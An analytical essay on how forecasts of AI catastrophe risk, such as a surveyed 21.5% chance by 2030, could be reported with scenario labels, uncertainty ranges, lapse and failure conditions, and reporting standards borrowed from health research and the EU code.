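In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are none for extinction from AI. The second is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork that looks more rigorous when expressed as a number.

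A good record on other questions is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If the disaster doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, both nearly perfect, although one estimate was 100 times the other. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

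Other evidence supports their doubts about forecasts of AI. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can score predictions of AGI, because it hasn't arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that every group had moved its dates closer in recent years, but none seemed especially reliable.

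Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) add a more basic objection in *Dark Speculation*. People can only assign a probability to an event they have thought of, and some of the worst harms from AI may be ones that nobody has thought of, so a list of 24 risks can't include them.

Sarma and colleagues reply that a forecast can be useful without being precise. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and governments could prepare for rapid AI progress in the same way. Some inputs to forecasts, such as spending on computing power, are also much easier to estimate than the date of AGI. This position overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since both favour preparations that make sense across many futures.

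Saeri and colleagues use probabilities for another purpose, to decide which risks deserve attention first. People might rank risks well even if all their numbers were too high. But the average severity of the top five risks in the Delphi study ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little. Schneider's argument for giving probabilities to climate scenarios is stronger. He argues that if experts give no probabilities, other people will supply their own.

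Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3% for extinction this century is unreliable, because there are no past cases to base it on and no one could check its accuracy in time to learn from it. Their objection is weaker for nearer questions with observable answers, such as whether AI will outperform researchers on month-long projects by a given year. Their argument also doesn't show that the risk is small, since an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high.

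### What climate research has that AI research lacks

Climate researchers can compare their results because they share a few scenarios, but AI researchers mostly invent their own. The OECD has four scenarios for 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute has three, and the British government has five. Nobody can say which of these corresponds to Saeri and colleagues' "Business as Usual", or therefore combine the 21.5% with a description of what AI would be able to do.

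Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, have started to build a larger set of scenarios for governments. They use four kinds of threat: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. Within each, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations. They don't weight the scenarios by likelihood, because they think ranking risks this way fails when experts disagree so widely. Their example is Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with COVID-19.

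Their set of scenarios is useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, but so far they have rated only 13 of 65 possible government responses, with at most two people rating each. The set can't be used as a sample of likely futures, because when several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the more severe ones.

AI research also lacks a measured exposure-response function. Researchers can estimate one for heat from decades of records, but most of the catastrophic harms from AI have never occurred, and AI researchers haven't agreed on a unit of exposure. It could be how capable the best system is, how many people use it, or how much control they hand over to it.

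Carpenter and colleagues use a simple model from insurance to show what is missing:

total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

*N* is the number of disasters in a period, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. For car or house insurance, an insurer can estimate both from past claims. For AI disasters, there are too few past cases to estimate *N*, and nobody can estimate *Z* without knowing what kind of disaster to expect.

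One proposal is for one group to write detailed accounts of possible disasters and for another, independent group to estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The method would make the conditions behind each estimate of harm unusually clear. The probabilities would still depend on judgment, and the vivid detail could inflate them.

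Masselot and colleagues also had to guess how deadly temperatures beyond a city's records would be, but they had a measured curve to extend, while AI researchers have only a few isolated measurements. For instance, Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. That result applies only to the AI of its time. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of AI would start to give researchers a curve to extend, but they would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many attempts would succeed, and how many people would die.

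## Should estimates of AI harm carry scenario labels, ranges and failure conditions?

When readers learn that experts see a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, they still don't know what the experts assumed, how much they disagreed or what would prove them wrong. A scenario label, a range and a failure condition can supply this information. But a vague label or an unexplained range can mislead readers as much as a number alone does.

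### What a label has to name

In safety engineering, the scenario is part of the definition of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies a 1981 definition of risk to AI: what can happen, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. "What can happen" means the events that lead to the harm, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. An estimate also depends on the background to those events: how capable AI is, how widely people use it, which safeguards companies have built in and which laws apply.

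The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how much an estimate can depend on background conditions. The institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the median expert's answers.

| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
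|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists in a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies protect their safeguards against tampering, and makers of synthetic genetic material must by law screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

AI had in fact already matched the virologists. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. A reader who saw only the 0.3% would not have known that the experts' own answers now pointed to a figure five times as high. For a single expert, the first two answers are consistent only if he or she gave the test result at most a 20% chance, because 0.20 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. (The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough guide to what the group believed.)

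The institute would have to ask the experts again before adopting the 1.5% as its best estimate. Since AI passed the test so early, they might decide that passing it is a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. Because the condition names a test, anyone can see when the experts should be asked again.

Nobody can check "business as usual" in the same way, and the phrase misled readers of RCP8.5. Saeri and colleagues used it to label one of their two scenarios. They kept the description of the other, "Pragmatic Mitigations", brief because a figure for spending on safeguards might have anchored the answers. That worry is reasonable, but a scenario can be specific without a spending figure. The biosecurity study, for example, describes its safeguards without giving a budget.

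Researchers could test whether describing a scenario's assumptions works better than giving it a label. One group of experts would see the label "business as usual", and another would read a short description of AI's capabilities, its use, its safeguards and the laws in force. Each expert would estimate the harm and then write down which policies they had imagined. If the description works better, the imagined policies should vary less within the second group. A third group could read the same description with a budget figure added. If this group's estimates moved towards the level of harm the figure implied, Saeri and colleagues were right to leave such figures out.

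Each assumption added to a label also makes the whole scenario less likely, so a precise label usually describes a world that won't quite happen. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming only assumptions that would noticeably change the harm, and by stating them as minimums or ranges, such as "AI can complete at least half of month-long software projects". A vague label doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can tell when it has stopped applying.

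### What a range has to explain

The decimal in "21.5%" suggests much more precision than anyone has about an event that has never happened. For this reason, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact probabilities.

Estimates of AI harm should give their ranges in numbers. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced AI models can follow to comply with EU law. It lets them express a risk as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but also in words such as "moderate". Readers of climate reports interpreted "very unlikely" in widely different ways, and "moderate" is even vaguer.

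A range around a probability needs more explanation than a range of deaths, because a probability already expresses uncertainty about whether something will happen. The range shows how far new evidence could move the probability. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either 5% or 35% and finds both equally believable. If the expert had to bet today, the sensible figure would be the average, 20%. But someone who is sure of 20% has much less reason to pay for research than someone who may soon learn that the chance is 5% or 35%.

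A range from a survey often describes the experts' median or average answer, so it doesn't show how far they disagreed. The biosecurity study gives intervals for its panel's median, and Saeri and colleagues give one for the average. Even the full spread of answers would cover only people who chose to take part. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

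If the choice of experts may have skewed a range, researchers should label the range correctly rather than leave it out, because an average alone has the same problem and also hides the experts' disagreement. They could report the middle half of the individual answers next to the interval for the average, and say how they chose the experts. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so others can calculate the spread too.

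Officials can act on a wide range for some decisions, despite complaints that it gives them nothing to act on. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and would reliably prevent a loss of $100 billion. If only money matters, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%. A range of 5 to 35% is entirely above 2%, so officials should buy the safeguard. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the threshold is 20%, and the range includes values on both sides of it, so it doesn't show whether to buy. Officials need to know that, because a single estimate of 21.5% would have seemed to justify the purchase.

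Saeri and colleagues count 18 of 24 risks as having at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and write that many risk management frameworks would consider such a chance "intolerable". But they also call 10% a reference level rather than an objective threshold, and warn that small changes in their definition of catastrophe could move some risks across it. The count is therefore less certain than their conclusion implies.

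### What could count as a failure before a catastrophe?

A failure condition commits people to saying in advance what would change their minds. For a catastrophe, the obvious condition is useless. Nobody wants to wait for the disaster, and waiting would show very little anyway. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 21.5% and another at 1%, and we start out trusting them equally. If no catastrophe happens, our trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 44%:

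0.785 / (0.785 + 0.99) = 0.44

A set of estimates is easier to check than a single one. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030, so on average at least 1.8 of them would. If the risks were independent, the chance that none did would be at most 15% (0.9 to the 18th power). The chance is probably higher than that, because the same events could make several catastrophes more or less likely together. Five years without a catastrophe would suggest that the percentages were too high, unless governments and companies had added safeguards in the meantime.

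Evidence available before a catastrophe has to come from the steps that lead to it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into such steps and estimates quantities such as the chance that each tactic succeeds and the damage from each successful attack. Researchers first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then give a range for how each step would change if AI reached a certain score on a test. A computer draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total risk.

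In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $50 million, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. Experts predict that AI with a certain test score would double the success rate and therefore the loss. Once AI reaches that score, researchers can run a safe simulation in which only some volunteers have its help. If the simulation is realistic and those volunteers succeed no more often than the others, researchers will know, without waiting for an attack, that the experts were wrong about how AI leads to harm.

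Such a result differs from a sign that the scenario no longer applies. The table shows the difference for an invented estimate of deaths from an AI-assisted epidemic. The estimate assumes that AI companies control access to their models and that no law requires screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

| Observation | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A new law requires makers of genetic material to screen every order | The scenario has lapsed, and the risk is probably lower |
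| Anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards | The scenario has lapsed, and the risk is probably higher |
| AI passes the virology test, but novices who use it do no better in laboratory trials | The causal account is wrong, because the test result doesn't translate into practical ability |
| Safeguards block far fewer dangerous requests than the experts assumed | The causal account is wrong, and the estimate is probably too low |
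| No epidemic happens in the first year | Very little, if the experts gave it only a 1 or 2% chance |

A useful failure condition also has to separate rival explanations. Sarma and colleagues give an example where this is difficult. If AI does a growing share of AI research, progress may be about to speed up sharply, or researchers may need more automation just to maintain the current pace. Researchers can't tell which is happening from the share alone, so they would also have to measure how fast AI improves.

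People's impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Newer tools may give a different result, but a failure condition should still depend on measured performance.

Smaller harms could provide another early test. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the level below "catastrophic" includes financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion. Harm on that scale should appear sooner and more often, and cybercrime records already exist for comparison. But Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A pandemic could begin without smaller outbreaks before it. An absence of small harms is therefore better evidence about fraud or cyberattacks than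 about engineered viruses.

Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI that can do most human work arrives in the late 2020s, governments may have to make their most important decisions before the evidence is available. They would then have to act on an estimate while researchers are still testing it. The failure condition would still help them decide when to reconsider.

### Do conditions weaken a warning?

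Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might object that every added condition gives governments and companies an excuse to wait. Under the European code, companies recognise the importance of precaution where scientists don't yet have the data for a complete assessment. Demanding complete information before any warning would conflict with that principle.

A condition doesn't have to delay action, though. The 2020 projection of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in Great Britain came with an explicit condition, and strict measures followed within days. That is only one case, and the virus was already killing people. In experiments, numerical ranges reduced trust much less than vague warnings did, but the experiments did not test warnings of catastrophe.

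Stating the conditions can make a warning more useful. In the biosecurity study, the experts' estimate of the chance of an epidemic falls from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies and governments add two kinds of safeguard. Readers who see both estimates with their conditions learn what the experts think would reduce the danger, while the higher estimate alone shows only that it is serious.

The objection is stronger when the conditions are vague. A company that dislikes regulation could point to any new safety policy and claim that "business as usual" no longer applies. That would be harder if the researchers had named the policy that would count.

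### Should experts withhold the numbers?

Carpenter and colleagues make the most basic case against probabilities, which is that probability theory requires events that people can describe and that don't overlap. They contrast AI with a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, so they only have to find out how often a given dose causes it. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, so probabilities lose "much of [their] meaning".

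This is a strong argument against a single figure for all harm from AI, but a weaker one against a figure for one well-defined outcome. Experts in the biosecurity study estimated the risk of any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Such an epidemic would count even if it began in a way no expert had imagined, and people could usually tell whether one had happened, though they might dispute its cause. The question therefore makes sense, although the experts may overlook some causes and give too low a number.

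Carpenter and colleagues also want experts to keep using numbers. They propose pairing detailed scenarios with independent estimates of probability and loss.

Withholding probabilities would also leave readers to supply their own, as Schneider warned about climate scenarios. A sensible rule would be to publish a probability when experts can define the outcome and name an observation that would change their estimate. When they can't, they could describe the scenario and explain why they give no probability.

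### Standards to borrow from

Health researchers already have a standard for reporting estimates, an 18-item checklist known as GATHER, which Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016) set out in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*. It came from a group of researchers and journal editors that WHO convened in 2014 because users often could not tell how estimates were produced, or whether a new estimate reflected a change in people's health or in the method.

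GATHER covers past and current health, so it has no items for scenarios or failure conditions. The European code comes closer to including such items for AI.

| | GATHER | European code |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate describes | Define the measure of health, the population and the period | Develop scenarios for each major risk |
| Assumptions | Discuss those that affect how readers should interpret the result | State those behind estimates of when a model will reach the next level of risk |
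| Range | Required, with a list of which uncertainties it includes and leaves out | Allowed, but words are enough |
| Conditions | None | State when the reasons for accepting a model's risks "would no longer hold" |
| Updates | Explain why an estimate has changed | Usually every six months for a company's most capable models, with a record of changes |

The most useful item to borrow from GATHER is the list of uncertainties that a range leaves out. If Saeri and colleagues had printed "this interval does not show disagreement among the experts" beside their percentages, fewer readers would misread them. The rule on updates would also help, because if a later panel gave 15% instead of 21.5%, readers would need to know whether AI had become safer or the panel had changed.

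The European code has the best existing example of lapse and failure conditions, but it combines the two. A company must update its report if its model becomes more capable or people start using it differently (a lapse), or if new evidence suggests that its assessment was "materially inaccurate" (a failure). The code doesn't require a threshold or a date for either. The conditions also concern a company's decision to release a model, and the full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may see only summaries.

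Neither standard guarantees a good estimate. Stevens and colleagues state that following GATHER is not a sign of a study's quality. A researcher could fill in every item and still have poor data or a biased panel, but other researchers would notice these problems more easily.

### One percentage, written out in full

The table expands the bare statement "There is a 21.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030" with details from Saeri and colleagues' study. Everything in italics is invented for illustration.

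| Element | Full statement |
|---|---|
| Estimate | A panel of AI experts put the chance at 21.5% on average. |
| Harm | AI systems with dangerous capabilities cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a similar scale in another area. |
| Horizon | Late 2025 to late 2030. |
| Assumptions | Organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. *AI's capabilities keep growing as fast as in 2025, and most large companies let it act without approving each step.* |
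| Range and its meaning | The 95% interval is 16.9 to 26.4%. It shows how much the average might differ with other experts of the same kind. *The middle half of the individual answers ran from 5 to 35%.* |
| Lapse condition | *The estimate no longer applies if, by 31 December 2027, the United States or China has a law in force that requires independent safety tests before companies release their most capable AI models.* |
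| Failure condition | *The estimate is probably too high if the assumptions still hold on 31 December 2028, but an independent register of incidents lists no case in which such AI caused at least 100 deaths or $100 million in losses.* |
| Review date | *The panel answers again on 1 April 2027 and every six months after that, and explains any change.* |

A journalist could not attach the invented assumptions to the real 21.5%, because the experts were not asked to assume them and might have given a different number if they had been. Researchers have to write such assumptions into the question before anyone answers it. A condition under which the estimate lapses is easier to add afterwards, because the original scenario already rules out new safeguards and someone only has to specify which ones would count.

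The failure condition is the weakest part of the example. "Dangerous capabilities" range from deception to weapons design, and a lack of smaller disasters would be weak evidence about the risk of a sudden pandemic. A separate estimate for biological weapons could have a better condition, based on laboratory trials. Estimates that cover a broad category of harm are harder to prove wrong, which is a good reason to publish narrower ones.

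An estimate for 2050 would need the same elements, with lapse conditions for several dates before then. Its assumptions about AI's capabilities would also need more attention, because small differences in the rate of progress add up over 25 years.

None of this fits into a headline, but one sentence can carry the essentials:

"If companies and governments add no new safeguards, dangerous AI has about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, experts estimate."

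The sentence has to keep the condition, the kind of harm and the date, and make clear that the number is a judgment by experts. "If" is safer than "unless companies and governments act" because "unless" would suggest that safeguards remove the danger, and the same panel still estimated a 12% chance with them. The decimal can be dropped, and the range and the other conditions can appear later in the story. The first paragraph should define "catastrophe", because many readers will imagine mass deaths, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion would also count.
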